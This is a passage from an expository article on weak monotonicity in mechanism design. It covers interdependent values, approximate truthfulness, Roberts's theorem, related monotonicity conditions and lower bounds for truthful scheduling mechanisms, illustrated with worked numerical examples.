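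Replacing a Bayesian mechanism with a dominant-strategy one also depends on randomisation. Yang and Yang prove that, with two agents and two alternatives, a Bayesian mechanism can match the expected payoffs of a deterministic dominant-strategy mechanism only if the two are equivalent for every set of reports. So an organiser who rejects lotteries cannot use a replacement to correct a Bayesian rule that violates weak monotonicity.

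Bachrach, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms*, study a seller who knows, for example, only the expected highest value among the bidders, or only the expected second-highest. The seller wants to maximize the expected revenue guaranteed under every distribution consistent with this information. A second-price auction achieves the best guarantee of any mechanism, with a random minimum price in the first case and no minimum price in the second, even when values may be correlated in an unknown way. The seller's advantage from bets therefore comes from knowing the correlation, and a seller who doesn't know it loses no guaranteed revenue by requiring dominant strategies.

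### Values that depend on what others know

A bidder for a painting may care what the other bidders think of it, because their opinions affect its resale value. In models of interdependent values, each agent has a private signal, and an agent's value for an alternative depends on everyone's signals. Honesty is then rarely a dominant strategy. If Ben misreports his signal, the mechanism computes Ann's values from false information, and she may want to misreport her own signal to compensate. Cohen and colleagues therefore use ex post incentive compatibility, under which honesty is best for every set of signals, provided the others are honest.

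Write v(a; s, w) for the agent's value for alternative a when the agent's signal is s and the others' true signals are w. Suppose that the rule chooses a at (s, w) and b at (t, w). With w fixed, the two constraints are

v(a; s, w) − p(s, w) ≥ v(b; s, w) − p(t, w) and

v(b; t, w) − p(t, w) ≥ v(a; t, w) − p(s, w).

Adding them gives

v(b; t, w) − v(a; t, w) ≥ v(b; s, w) − v(a; s, w),

which is weak monotonicity with the others' signals held fixed. Kim-Sau Chung and Jeffrey Ely proved a more general result, which Cohen and colleagues use: a condition that characterises truthful rules for private values also characterises ex post truthful rules if one applies it separately at each w. Once w is fixed, the agent's signal determines a list of values, just as a private type does.

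Cohen and colleagues give an example with a bridge, a library and a train station. When the second agent's signal is 1 and the first agent's is s, the three projects are worth 3, s/2 + 1 and 2s to the first agent. Total value is highest for the bridge until s reaches 5/3, then for the library until s reaches 3, and then for the station. The condition holds because each switch is to a project whose value to the first agent rises faster with s, at rates of 0, 1/2 and 2. With prices of 7/6 for the bridge, 0 for the library and 3.5 for the station, the first agent does best by choosing the project with the highest total value at every s.

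Maximising total value always gives a weakly monotone rule with private values, but not always with interdependent values. The proof for private values relied on the others' total value for each alternative staying the same when one agent's report changed. With interdependent values, the agent's signal also affects the others' values. Gershkov and colleagues adapt an example from Eric Maskin in which two bidders each value an item at their own signal plus twice the other's, and each signal is 1 or 10 with equal chance. The bidder with the lower signal values the item more, so to maximise total value the seller must give it to that bidder, tossing a coin if the signals are equal. If the rival's signal is 1 and a bidder's signal rises from 1 to 10, the item's value to the bidder rises from 3 to 12, but the bidder's chance of winning falls from 1/2 to 0.

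Because of this violation, no ex post incentive compatible mechanism can reach the highest possible expected value, 18.75. The most such a mechanism can achieve is 16.5, which the seller can get by always tossing a coin. A Bayesian mechanism can reach 16.875 with a rule that gives both types of bidder the same average chance of winning, 3/8. Under this rule, a bidder facing a rival with signal 10 sees their chance fall from 3/4 to 1/2 as their own signal rises.

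The condition of Müller and colleagues covers interdependent values as well. Writing E for the average over w, it is

E[v(f(t, w); t, w) − v(f(s, w); t, w)] ≥ E[v(f(t, w); s, w) − v(f(s, w); s, w)].

In general, one has to average the differences in value and not just the choice probabilities, because an alternative may be worth more at the signals of the others that make the rule choose it. Choice probabilities are enough in the model of *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1998), where values are weighted sums of independent signals. There, the others' signals add the same amount to an alternative's value whatever the agent's own signal is, so their contribution cancels out of the differences.

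### Small gains from lying

People may not look for every small advantage, and an organiser may be content if no lie gains an agent more than some amount ε. Balseiro, Besbes and Castro (2021), in *Mechanism Design under Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, point out that buyers may lack the information or computing power to find their best response. If the rule moves from a to b when the agent's valuation changes from v to u, the two constraints become

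v(a) − p(v) ≥ v(b) − p(u) − ε and

u(b) − p(u) ≥ u(a) − p(v) − ε.

Each constraint is looser by ε, so their sum is looser by 2ε:

u(b) − v(b) ≥ u(a) − v(a) − 2ε.

The rule that wrongly switches from the library to the park when Ann reports 6, 5 and 0 violates the original inequality by 2, so ε must be at least 1, as found earlier. For random rules, the condition is (f(u) − f(v)) · (u − v) ≥ −2ε. Averaging this condition over the others' independent types gives the Bayesian version.

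The looser condition restricts large changes in value much more than small ones. With one item and ε = 0.01, the chance of winning can fall by at most 2 percentage points when the bidder's value rises from 1 to 2, but it can fall from 100% to 0% when the value rises from 1 to 1.02. Balseiro and colleagues study a seller with one buyer and show that, if revenue varies smoothly around the best price, tolerating gains of ε can raise revenue by an amount of order ε^(2/3), which is 0.01 when ε is 0.001. Only random mechanisms achieve this, since deterministic ones raise revenue by an amount of order ε.

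Other results go from monotonicity to truthfulness. *Bayesian Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2009) shows that if each type is a single number and the average chance of winning is nearly monotone, suitable payments limit the expected gain from lying to a small ε. This is useful when an organiser can only estimate these chances by running an algorithm on random samples. *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026) applies the idea to an auction that uses samples from a diffusion model, a type of image-generating AI. The allocation rule is only approximately monotone. In a two-bidder test with one bid fixed at 0.3, the other bidder's relative gain from lying stayed below 4% at all nine true values tried.

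### Finite sets of types

Organisers often work with a finite list of types so that a computer can check every constraint when searching for a good mechanism. Weak monotonicity is still necessary in this setting, because each proof of necessity compares only two types at a time. Lundy and Fu (2020), in *Limitations of Incentive Compatibility on Discrete Type Spaces*, state the condition for random rules on such lists.

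But a rule that is truthful on the listed types may not extend to the types between them. With one agent, the rule is easy to extend, because the organiser can keep the price list and let each new type choose from it. With several agents, each has a separate price list, and their best choices may be incompatible. Lundy and Fu construct a rule for two agents, each with four possible types, that is truthful without payments. No deterministic truthful rule makes the same choices at those types and also covers all their weighted averages. In a larger example, no truthful rule can do this, even a random one.

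The organiser could instead make agents whose type is not on the list report one that is, but these agents may have no dominant strategy, so they would have to guess what the others will report. Dobzinski, Fu and Kleinberg showed in 2015 that the problem does not arise if each type is a single number. Lundy and Fu add that a truthful extension also exists if the organiser can always give agents less than a feasible allocation would, for example by leaving items unsold.

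## Why this condition and not another kind of monotonicity?

Several other conditions require a choice rule to respond in a sensible direction to changes in agents' values, and some have similar names. A truthful mechanism has to satisfy only a few of them. Cyclic monotonicity is one of these few, and it extends weak monotonicity to longer cycles of valuations. In the table, an alternative's "gain" for an agent is the change in the agent's value for it.

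| Condition | Requirement | Does truthfulness require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak monotonicity | If one agent's change moves the choice from a to b, b gains at least as much as a for that agent | Yes |
| Positive association of differences | If a gains more than every other alternative for every agent, the rule still picks a | Yes, but it is empty in most auctions |
| Strong positive association of differences | If a gains at least as much as every other alternative for every agent, the rule still picks a | No |
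| Generalised weak monotonicity | If changes by any number of agents move the choice from a to b, b gains at least as much as a for at least one agent | Only on some domains |
| Strong monotonicity | If one agent's change moves the choice from a to b, b gains more than a for that agent | No |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If the choice moves from a to b, at least one agent's difference in value between a and b has changed | No |
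| The condition without money | If one agent's change moves the choice from a to b, the agent liked a at least as much as b before, and likes b at least as much as a now | Only if there are no payments |
| Maskin monotonicity | If a falls behind no other alternative in anyone's ranking, the rule still picks a | No |

### Positive association of differences

Kevin Roberts used this condition in 1979 to study agents who can have any valuation at all. Let v and u now stand for the valuations of all the agents together, and suppose that the rule picks a at v. The condition is that

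if uᵢ(a) − vᵢ(a) > uᵢ(b) − vᵢ(b) for every agent i and every other alternative b, then f(u) = a.

For example, the town builds the library when Ann values the park, the library and the road at 6, 3 and 0 and Ben values them at 0, 5 and 4. If Ann's values change to 6, 5 and 1 and Ben's to 1, 8 and 5, the town must still build the library, because its value rises by 2 for Ann and 3 for Ben, while the value of each other project rises by at most 1 for either.

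Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that weak monotonicity implies positive association of differences by changing the valuations from v to u one agent at a time. Ann's valuation changes first. If the choice moved from a to some b, weak monotonicity would require Ann's value for b to have risen at least as much as her value for a. But her value for a rose strictly more, so the choice is still a. The same argument applies to Ben and then to each remaining agent, so the choice is still a once all the valuations have changed to u. Every truthful mechanism is weakly monotone, so it also satisfies positive association of differences.

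The converse fails even with one agent. Consider a rule for three identical units that gives a buyer nothing if the first and third marginal values are both zero, and all three units otherwise. It violates weak monotonicity, as shown earlier, but Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that it satisfies Roberts's condition. If the buyer has three units, the condition applies only when the value of three units rises by more than the value of two. The third marginal value must then have risen above zero, so the buyer still gets all three. If the buyer has nothing, the condition applies only when the value of having nothing rises by more than the value of one unit. The first marginal value, which was zero, would have to fall below zero, which is impossible.

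The condition applies only when the chosen alternative gains strictly more than the others for everyone, so in most auctions it rules out nothing. Suppose a painting can go to Ann, go to Ben or stay unsold, and Ann wins it. Ben values "Ann wins" and "unsold" at zero whatever his type, so the first can never gain more than the second for him, and the condition never applies. Even a rule that always gives the painting to the lowest bidder satisfies it, although that rule violates weak monotonicity.

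Bikhchandani and colleagues use this argument to conclude that the condition imposes no restriction in auctions with two or more buyers. The argument requires an allocation that differs from the chosen one for exactly one buyer. If the seller must sell the painting to either Ann or Ben, no such allocation exists, and the condition does impose a restriction, since Ann must keep the painting when her value rises and Ben's falls. With a third bidder, it again imposes none, because that bidder doesn't care which of the other two wins.

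### Roberts's theorem

When agents can have any valuation, positive association of differences is a powerful condition. Roberts used it to show that implementable rules must be affine maximisers, which pick the alternative a with the highest score

λ₁v₁(a) + … + λₙvₙ(a) + k(a).

The weights λ are nonnegative and not all zero, and k(a) is a fixed bonus for alternative a. As stated in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (Mishra and Sen, 2010), the theorem is that every implementable rule is an affine maximiser if there are at least three alternatives, each agent may value each alternative at any real number, and every alternative wins at some reports.

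Suppose the town counts Ann's values twice and gives the park a bonus of 2. With the original values, the scores are 14 for the park, 11 for the library and 4 for the road, so the town builds the park. To give Ann no reason to misreport her values, the town can adapt Clarke's payments. Without her values, the library would score 5 and the park 2. The town divides the difference of 3 by Ann's weight of 2 and charges her 1.5.

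Mishra and Sen describe the theorem as the counterpart of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem for settings with money. Without payments, only dictatorships are safe from misreporting. With payments, rules that weigh people's values against each other are also safe, but rules that combine the values in a more complicated way are not.

With two alternatives, more complicated rules are possible. One earlier example built the park instead of the library whenever Ben's difference plus the cube of Ann's difference was at least zero. Suppose the town applied this rule to each pair of projects when choosing among a park, a library and a road, which Ann values at 0, 1 and 2 and Ben values at 4, 2 and 0. The park beats the library, because (−1)³ + 2 = 1, and the library beats the road for the same reason. But the road beats the park, because (−2)³ + 4 = −4, so whichever project the town builds, another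 one beats it.

*Truthful Implementation and Preference Aggregation in Restricted Domains* (Carbajal, McLennan and Tourky, 2012) turns this kind of consistency into a proof, following an argument from *Two simplified proofs for Roberts' theorem* (Lavi, Mu'Alem and Nisan). For alternatives x and y, the proof lists each agent's value for x minus the same agent's value for y. Apart from boundary cases, this list alone determines which of x and y can win. If x beats y at one list and y beats z at another, then x beats z at the sum of the two lists, because some valuations produce both lists at once and make every other alternative unattractive.

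The same set of lists is winning for every pair once each pair is adjusted by a constant, which becomes the difference between two bonuses. This set is convex because it contains the sum of any two of its members and half of any member. The losing lists are the winning lists with their signs reversed, so the boundary must be flat, and the weights λ give its slope. The cube rule fails this test because leads of −1 and 2 are winning but leads of −2 and 4 are losing.

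The theorem has a partial converse, with an exception that Carbajal and colleagues correct. Suppose the town always builds Ann's favourite project, breaking ties by picking the one Ben likes least. This rule is an affine maximiser in which Ben's weight is zero. Suppose also that Ann is indifferent between the park and the library and likes the road less. If Ben values the park, library and road at 0, 5 and 4, the town builds the park. If he values them at 5, 0 and 4, it builds the library. The choice switches from the park to the library even though the park's value to Ben has risen by 5 and the library's has fallen by 5, so the rule violates weak monotonicity and no payments can make it truthful.

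This rule satisfies positive association of differences, because whenever that condition applies to a change, the old choice becomes Ann's only favourite. So even when valuations are unrestricted, weak monotonicity excludes some rules that Roberts's condition allows. Carbajal and colleagues also require that, when the agents with positive weight leave several alternatives tied, the choice among these be implementable for the other agents. They call rules that meet this requirement lexicographic affine maximisers. The town would meet it by settling Ann's ties in favour of the project Ben likes most.

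Designers use the theorem to narrow their search. In *Automated Design of Affine Maximizer Mechanisms in Dynamic Settings* (2024), a mechanism makes a sequence of decisions, each affecting the situation for the next. The designer chooses one weight for each agent and one bonus for each combination of situation and action. The theorem also extends beyond quasi-linear utility. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) proves a version for certain other preferences, using willingness to pay in place of values. That version applies to mechanisms that never pay anyone and never leave anyone worse off for taking part.

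### What changes when valuations are restricted

Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that auctions violate Roberts's assumption because a bidder usually doesn't care what the others receive, and values a larger bundle at least as much as a smaller one it contains. These restrictions rule out many valuations, which makes other truthful rules possible.

The broadband rule is one of them. It gives each person a connection if their own value exceeds twice the other's value minus 10, so it connects both people when both values are 9 and neither when both are 11. No affine maximiser could switch from both to neither when the values rise from 9 to 11, because the rise increases the score for connecting both people relative to the score for connecting neither.

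Some of these additional rules are useful. According to *No truthful mechanism can be better than n approximate* (2017), some truthful auctions of identical units outperform every Vickrey-Clarke-Groves-type mechanism for the same problem.

The theorem can fail when values are capped, even if agents care about every alternative. Mishra and Sen give an example that they credit to Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn and Benny Moldovanu. Applied to the town, it supposes that all values lie between 0 and 1. The town subtracts 1.5 from the park's total and builds the project with the highest resulting total, except that it builds the road whenever Ann values the road at least 0.5 more than the library and Ben values the library at least 0.5 more than the road.

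Suppose Ann values the library at 0.1 and the road at 0.7, while Ben values them at 0.9 and 0.1. The library's total is 1.0 and the road's is 0.8, but the exception applies, so the town builds the road. When Ann's lead for the road and Ben's lead for the library are both below 0.5, the town builds the project with the larger lead. An affine maximiser could match those choices only by giving Ann and Ben equal weights and the two projects equal bonuses, and it would then choose the library in this example.

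Suitable prices still make the rule truthful. Given Ben's report, the road costs Ann 0.5 more than the library, instead of the 0.8 more it would cost her if the rule maximized total value. If Ann reports that the road is worth at least 0.5 more to her than the library, Ben can't get the library whatever he reports.

The cap on values prevents the same kind of cycle as with the cube rule. Each value is below 1, so two values add up to less than 2, and the park's adjusted total stays below 0.5. If that total could reach 0.9, the park would beat the road and lose to the library, while the exception would make the road beat the library.

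Mishra and Sen show that a form of the theorem still holds with the cap if the rule is neutral, meaning that it treats all alternatives alike. If each agent's values for all the alternatives can be anything within the same open interval, every neutral implementable rule maximises a weighted sum of values with no bonuses. This result does not apply to the town's rule, which is not neutral because it puts the park at a disadvantage.

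Carbajal and colleagues instead ask how much of the unrestricted domain the theorem needs. They define two properties, flexibility and elevation of pairs. Roughly, for any two or three alternatives, the domain must contain valuations that make these more attractive relative to all others, without fixing the agent's preferences among them. On such a domain, a rule is implementable exactly when it always picks the same alternative, chooses between only two alternatives using thresholds, or is a lexicographic affine maximiser.

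Carbajal and colleagues' extension of Roberts's theorem covers some problems with infinitely many alternatives, such as where to put a station along a railway line, if people can have any valuation that varies continuously with the location. If valuations were unrestricted, Roberts's theorem would have little content here, because a weighted sum of values might have no maximum. The extension also covers some finite problems with restricted values, such as those with at least five alternatives where each agent values at least two of them at zero and the rest at any positive amounts. They give the example of firms that receive trading routes, where a rival's route can make a firm's own route worthless.

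Removing the upper limit on values does not by itself ensure that every truthful rule is an affine maximiser. In one counterexample, values have no upper limit, but both agents always value one particular alternative no more than any of the other three. A truthful rule can pick this alternative at certain reports where both agents are indifferent among all four at their prices, and no affine maximiser makes the same choices as this rule.

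### Conditions on joint changes

Weak monotonicity is not sufficient for truthfulness on some small domains, such as short lists of valuations, so Bikhchandani and colleagues tried two stronger conditions that might be. Strong positive association of differences requires the rule to keep its chosen alternative when that alternative gains at least as much as every other for every agent, even if the gains are equal. Generalised weak monotonicity allows any number of agents to change their valuations at once and requires the new alternative to gain at least as much as the old one for at least one agent.

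The broadband rule is truthful but violates both conditions. When both people's values rise from 9 to 11, connecting both becomes worth 2 more to each, and no other alternative gains more for either. Strong positive association of differences would therefore require both to stay connected. Generalised weak monotonicity would forbid the switch to connecting nobody, because that alternative becomes worth no more to either person.

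Carbajal and colleagues call the second condition "monotonicity in differences" and show that it is necessary on domains that allow elevation of pairs. Suppose that a truthful rule picked x under one set of valuations and y under a second, although x had gained more than y for every agent. Elevation of pairs guarantees a third set in which, for every agent, x has gained on every other alternative compared with the first set, and y has gained on every other alternative compared with the second. By positive association of differences, the rule would have to pick both x and y there, which is impossible. No such third set exists in the broadband problem, because Ann doesn't care whether Ben has a connection, so connecting both can never gain on connecting only Ann for her.

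Generalised weak monotonicity can't replace weak monotonicity as a test because its requirement has to hold for only one person. If only Ann changes her report, all of Ben's gains are zero, so Ben always satisfies it. Carbajal and colleagues describe a rule for three people in which each of the first two gets a unit only if their own value is below the sum of the other two values minus 10. The third person gets a unit if their value is positive. This rule satisfies the generalised condition because the third person is either indifferent to the change or supports it. But the first person can lose a unit by valuing it more, so no payments make the rule truthful.

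### Strict gains and irrelevant alternatives

Lavi, Mu'alem and Nisan defined strong monotonicity in 2003 by making the inequality strict. If one agent's change from v to u moves the choice from a to b, then

u(b) − v(b) > u(a) − v(a).

Maximising total value satisfies this condition if the town breaks ties in a fixed order, such as the park before the library before the road. If the choice moves from the park to the library, the library must have a strictly higher total than the park after the change, because the park would win a tie. If the choice moves from the library to the park, the park must have had a strictly lower total than the library before the change. Either way, one of the two inequalities in the proof of weak monotonicity is strict, so their sum is too.

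A truthful rule can violate the strict condition if it breaks ties irregularly. In the earlier example, the park and the library tied when Ann reported 8, 3 and 0, and again when she reported 9, 4 and 0. The town could build the park in the first case and the library in the second, and the rule would still be truthful. This violates the strict condition because Ann's reported values for the two projects both rose by 1.

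A related condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, takes its name from Kenneth Arrow's work on voting. It requires that people's values for the road not affect whether the town prefers the park or the library. Formally, if a rule picks a at one set of valuations and b at another, at least one agent's difference in value between a and b must have changed. When only Ann has changed her report, that agent must be Ann. Weak monotonicity does not let her difference move towards a, so it must have moved towards b. Therefore, weak monotonicity and independence of irrelevant alternatives together imply strong monotonicity.

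Bikhchandani and colleagues note that the 2003 paper found an additional property that, combined with weak monotonicity, leads back to affine maximisers. Truthfulness alone does not guarantee such a property, as the broadband rule shows without any ties. When both values are 9 and Ann's alone rises to 11, Ben loses his connection. Ann is connected in both alternatives, so she is indifferent between them before and after the change, and Ben's difference between them stays at 9. The choice therefore changes although nobody's difference does, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. It also violates strong monotonicity, because both alternatives gain the same amount, 2, for Ann.

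This violation depends on Ann not caring about Ben's connection. Mishra and Sen prove that every implementable rule satisfies a version of independence if each agent's values for all alternatives can vary freely within an open interval. To deal with ties, they consider the set of alternatives that would each win if everyone's value for it rose by any amount, however small. If the park is in this set and the library is not, no change in people's values for the road can bring the library into it.

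### Choice rules without money

Some reference works use the name "strong monotonicity" for a different condition, which applies to mechanisms without payments. It follows from the two truthfulness constraints if we set every payment to zero. An agent with valuation v who gets a must not prefer b, and an agent with valuation u who gets b must not prefer a, so

v(a) ≥ v(b) and u(b) ≥ u(a).

Before the change, when the agent's valuation was v, the agent must have liked the old alternative a at least as much as the new alternative b. Afterwards, when the valuation is u, the agent must like b at least as much as a. So v(b) − v(a) is at most zero and u(b) − u(a) is at least zero, which implies weak monotonicity. Since every price is zero, the boundary between two alternatives in the geometric picture has to lie where the agent values them equally.

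The rule that maximises total value violates this condition. The town builds the library when Ann reports 6, 3 and 0 and the park when she reports 10, 4 and 0. But with values of 6, 3 and 0 she already prefers the park, so without payments she would report 10, 4 and 0 to get it. She reports truthfully only because the town charges her 5 more for the park than for the library.

A rule that always builds Ann's favourite passes the test. So does choosing a location along a street by taking the median of people's reported ideal points, when each person likes other points less the further they are from their ideal. Someone whose ideal point is to the left of the median can move the median only to the right by misreporting, which makes the outcome worse for them. For mechanisms without payments, the condition is sufficient as well as necessary, because the inequalities for all pairs of valuations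 are the definition of truthfulness.

### Maskin monotonicity

Eric Maskin's condition applies to a different problem, in which the agents know one another's preferences but the organiser does not. The organiser has a rule that lists the acceptable outcomes for each set of preferences, and wants a procedure whose Nash equilibria lead to exactly those outcomes. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. As Maskin and Sjostrom (2002) state it in *Implementation Theory*, the condition requires an acceptable outcome to remain acceptable if preferences change without making it fall relative to any other outcome in anyone's ranking.

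This is necessary because an equilibrium can survive a change in preferences. In an equilibrium that leads to outcome a, each agent could reach certain other outcomes by acting differently, but likes none better than a. If a does not fall relative to any of these when preferences change, the same actions are still an equilibrium and still lead to a. Since every equilibrium must lead to an acceptable outcome, a must still be acceptable. In *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (1999), which had circulated since 1977, Maskin also proved a partial converse. With at least three agents, the condition is sufficient if an outcome is acceptable whenever all agents, or all but one, rank it first. Maskin and Sjostrom use "strong monotonicity" for yet another condition, which strengthens Maskin's and also concerns Nash equilibria.

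The choice rule of a truthful mechanism can violate Maskin monotonicity because rankings don't show how much more someone values one project than another. When Ann's values for the park, the library and the road change from 6, 3 and 0 to 10, 4 and 0, her ranking stays the same. The library has not fallen in her ranking or in Ben's, but the town switches from the library to the park.

If an outcome also includes everyone's payments, rankings do reflect the size of these differences, but the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism still violates Maskin monotonicity. With the original values, the town builds the library, Ann pays nothing and Ben pays 3. If Ann's value for the library rises from 3 to 4, this outcome does not fall in anyone's ranking, so Maskin monotonicity would require it to remain acceptable. The mechanism, however, now charges Ben only 2. Honesty is still a dominant strategy for both,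 but in another equilibrium Ann reports 3 instead of 4. She loses nothing by lying, and Ben pays 3.

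## Which choice rules does it rule out?

To prove that no payment rule can make a choice rule truthful, it is enough to find two valuations of one agent that violate weak monotonicity while the other agents' reports stay fixed. One such pair rules out all of the infinitely many possible payment rules, so there is no need to check them individually. The same reasoning can show that every truthful mechanism for a given task sometimes performs badly, even when no one can list all of those mechanisms.

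### Favouring the worst-off agent

Someone who cares about fairness might want the alternative that is best for the worst-off agent. This max-min rule looks at the lowest value that any agent has for each alternative and picks the alternative where that value is highest. Lavi, Mu'alem and Nisan used a small matching problem to show that no payments can make it truthful. Two agents each get one of two items, g1 and g2. Agent 1 values g1 at 2 and g2 at 1, and agent 2 has one of two valuations:

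| Agent 2's values for g1 and g2 | Lowest value if agent 2 gets g2 | Lowest value if agent 2 gets g1 | Agent 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 4 | 2 | 1 | g2 |
| 2, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | g1 |

When agent 2's value for g1 falls from 10 to 2 and its value for g2 falls from 4 to 0.5, the rule moves agent 2 from g2 to g1. The value of g1 changes by −8 and the value of g2 by −3.5. Weak monotonicity would require −8 ≥ −3.5, so the rule violates it.

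To prevent both lies, the extra charge for g1 would have to be at least 6 and at most 1.5. Whatever the organiser charges, agent 2 gains at least 2.25 from one of the lies.

The rule fails because it rewards agents for appearing badly off. Agent 2 gets the better item by reporting low values for both items. In a truthful mechanism with two alternatives, only the difference between an agent's two values can affect the choice, except when there is a tie. An organiser who knows in advance that agent 2 is poor could still give agent 2's values a fixed extra weight, as an affine maximiser does, because agent 2's report cannot change that weight.

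### Finishing a set of tasks as early as possible

A similar problem arises when an organiser wants to spread a set of tasks evenly across n machines by minimising the makespan, the time at which the last machine stops. Only a machine's owner knows how long each task would take on it. The machines are "unrelated", which means that a machine may be fast at one task and slow at another. An owner's utility is the payment received minus the total time the machine works.

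Times are costs, so the inequality turns round. If an owner's report changes from t to t′ and the machine's set of tasks changes from A to B, weak monotonicity requires

t′(B) − t(B) ≤ t′(A) − t(A),

where t(A) is the total time for the tasks in A. Tasks that belong to both sets cancel. The reported time for the tasks the machine gains must therefore not have risen by more than the reported time for the tasks it loses.

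The rule that minimises the time at which the last machine finishes violates weak monotonicity. Suppose that two machines share four tasks, each of which takes 1 hour on either machine. The rule gives each machine two tasks, and both finish after 2 hours. Now let machine 1's times change to 0.1 hours for each of its own tasks and 1.1 hours for each of the other two. In the best schedule, machine 1 keeps its two tasks and takes on a third, even though its time for that third task has risen. Machine 1 then works for 0.1 + 0.1 + 1.1 = 1.3 hours and machine 2 for 1 hour.

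Machine 1 kept all its tasks and gained another whose time had risen by 0.1, which violates the condition. The extra payment for the third task, measured in hours, would have to be both at most 1 and at least 1.1.

### Why no truthful mechanism can beat a ratio of 2

No truthful mechanism can always find the best schedule, and the approximation ratio measures how close a mechanism comes. A mechanism has a ratio of c if its finishing time is never more than c times the shortest possible. In *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, Nisan and Ronen proved that no deterministic truthful mechanism has a ratio below 2. They did so by extending the example with four tasks to every truthful mechanism.

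Suppose there are two machines and at least three tasks, each of which takes 1 hour on either machine. Any other machines are far too slow to use. However the mechanism divides the tasks, one machine gets at least as many as the other. We call this machine 2 and write x for the number of tasks it gets.

Suppose machine 1's time falls to a tiny amount ε for each task it has and rises to 1 + ε for each task it doesn't have. As shown earlier, machine 1 must then keep the same tasks. There are only two machines, so machine 2 must keep its tasks too, and the mechanism still takes x hours.

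If x is even, machine 1 could do half of machine 2's tasks in addition to its own. Both machines would then finish after about x/2 hours, while the mechanism takes almost twice as long. In the example with four tasks split equally, the mechanism takes 2 hours instead of 1.3. With ε = 0.01 instead of 0.1, the best schedule takes 1.03 hours, and the ratio of the mechanism's time to the best time rises to about 1.94.

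If x is odd, it is at least 3, and the proof also lowers machine 2's time for one of its own tasks to ε. Machine 2 keeps its tasks (tiny adjustments to its other times rule out ties), and an even number of long tasks is left to share.

Nisan and Ronen made this argument with price lists, before the term weak monotonicity existed.

A Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism gives an upper limit of n on the ratio, where n is the number of machines. It assigns each task to the fastest machine for that task and pays the machine's owner the second-shortest reported time. This minimises the machines' total work, so the total is no more than in the best schedule, where it is at most n times the finishing time. The mechanism's finishing time can't exceed its total work, so it is at most n times the best possible.

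*Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling* (Li, 2026) gives an example in which the ratio can come arbitrarily close to n. Suppose each of n tasks takes 1 hour on machine 1 and slightly more on every other machine. The mechanism gives all the tasks to machine 1, which needs n hours, although the machines could share them and finish in little more than 1 hour.

For two machines, the upper and lower bounds are both 2. For n > 2 machines, Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no deterministic truthful mechanism has a ratio below n. They could prove this only for special kinds of mechanism, such as those in which the price for a set of tasks is the sum of the prices for the individual tasks.

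### From 2 to n

Progress on the general conjecture was slow. In 2007, George Christodoulou, Elias Koutsoupias and Angelina Vidali raised the lower bound to 1 + √2, about 2.41, and Koutsoupias and Vidali raised it to about 2.62. Giannakopoulos, Hammerl and Poças raised it to about 2.75 in *A New Lower Bound for Deterministic Truthful Scheduling* (2020). Dobzinski and Shaulker then raised it to 3 in *Improved Lower Bounds for Truthful Scheduling* (2020).

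None of these bounds kept growing with the number of machines. The first that did was 1 + √(n − 1), which Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Annamária Kovács proved in *On the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2020). For 101 machines, it gives a ratio of at least 11. The same three researchers proved the full bound of n in 2023, in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture*.

The proof arranges the machines in a star. One machine, the root, shares one task with each of the other n − 1 machines, the leaves, and every other machine would take extremely long on that task. Each leaf needs z hours for its task. If the mechanism gives all these tasks to the root, and the root needs (n − 1)z hours for them, the mechanism's ratio is n − 1, because the leaves could have finished in z hours. Adding a z-hour task that only the root can do raises the root's total to nz hours. The better schedule still takes z hours,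 because the root does this task while the leaves do theirs, so the ratio rises to n.

The difficulty is to show that every mechanism with a limited ratio must make this mistake somewhere. Weak monotonicity enters at several points.

Weak monotonicity can be used to derive thresholds. If only the times for one task vary, the choice of who gets that task is still weakly monotone. If only machines i and j can get the task and j needs z hours, then i gets it if i's time is below a threshold ψ(z), and not if it is above. Machine j also has a threshold that depends on i's time, and the two threshold functions are essentially inverses of each other. By Young's inequality, the areas under them between 0 and any number a add up to at least a².

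A mechanism therefore can't make both machines' thresholds low. If i gets the task only when its time is less than half of j's, i's threshold is z/2 but j's is 2z. The thresholds are at least z on average, taken over both machines and over the possible values of z, weighted by size. So for some z, some machine's thresholds against the other n − 1 machines add up to almost (n − 1)z or more. This machine becomes the root.

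Each threshold applies when the root's other tasks take no time. The proof requires the root to keep all its tasks when their times rise together to just below the thresholds. Weak monotonicity limits how this could fail. With two tasks, the pairs of times at which the root gets both tasks form either a rectangle or a rectangle with one corner cut off along a line where the sum of the two times is constant. The proof requires a star whose region has this corner intact.

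To find one, Christodoulou and colleagues put many parallel tasks between the same two machines. Every task outside the final star takes zero time on one of its machines, so these tasks do not lengthen the best schedule. By an earlier classification of weakly monotone rules for two machines and two tasks, the rule for any two parallel tasks either decides each task separately or minimises a weighted sum of times plus constants, apart from special cases. If the rule were of the weighted kind and did not also decide each task separately, the mechanism's ratio would have no limit. The proof uses this to show, by induction on the number of leaves, that most stars have an intact corner when there are enough parallel tasks.

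Weak monotonicity also completes the argument. The root's time for its extra task rises from zero to z, while its times for the star's tasks fall by a tiny amount. The root must do the extra task either way, so that change cancels. A machine can't lose a task whose time has fallen if nothing else relevant has changed, so the root keeps the whole star.

The bound holds however much computing time the mechanism uses, so it results from the truthfulness requirement alone. If the organiser knows the true times, a fast algorithm can always find a schedule that finishes within twice the shortest possible time.

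### Coin tosses halve the loss

Randomized mechanisms can do better than a ratio of n. Nisan and Ronen give a mechanism for two machines that picks a favoured machine for each task by coin toss. The favoured machine gets the task unless it needs more than 4/3 of the other machine's time. The mechanism is truthful for every result of the coin tosses, and its expected finishing time is at most 7/4 of the shortest possible.

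For larger n, researchers long had a mechanism with a ratio of (n + 5)/2 but a lower bound of only 2 − 1/n, so randomization might still have kept the ratio from growing with n. In September 2026, *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling* gave a lower bound of about n/12 for mechanisms that choose at random from a discrete list of deterministic truthful mechanisms.

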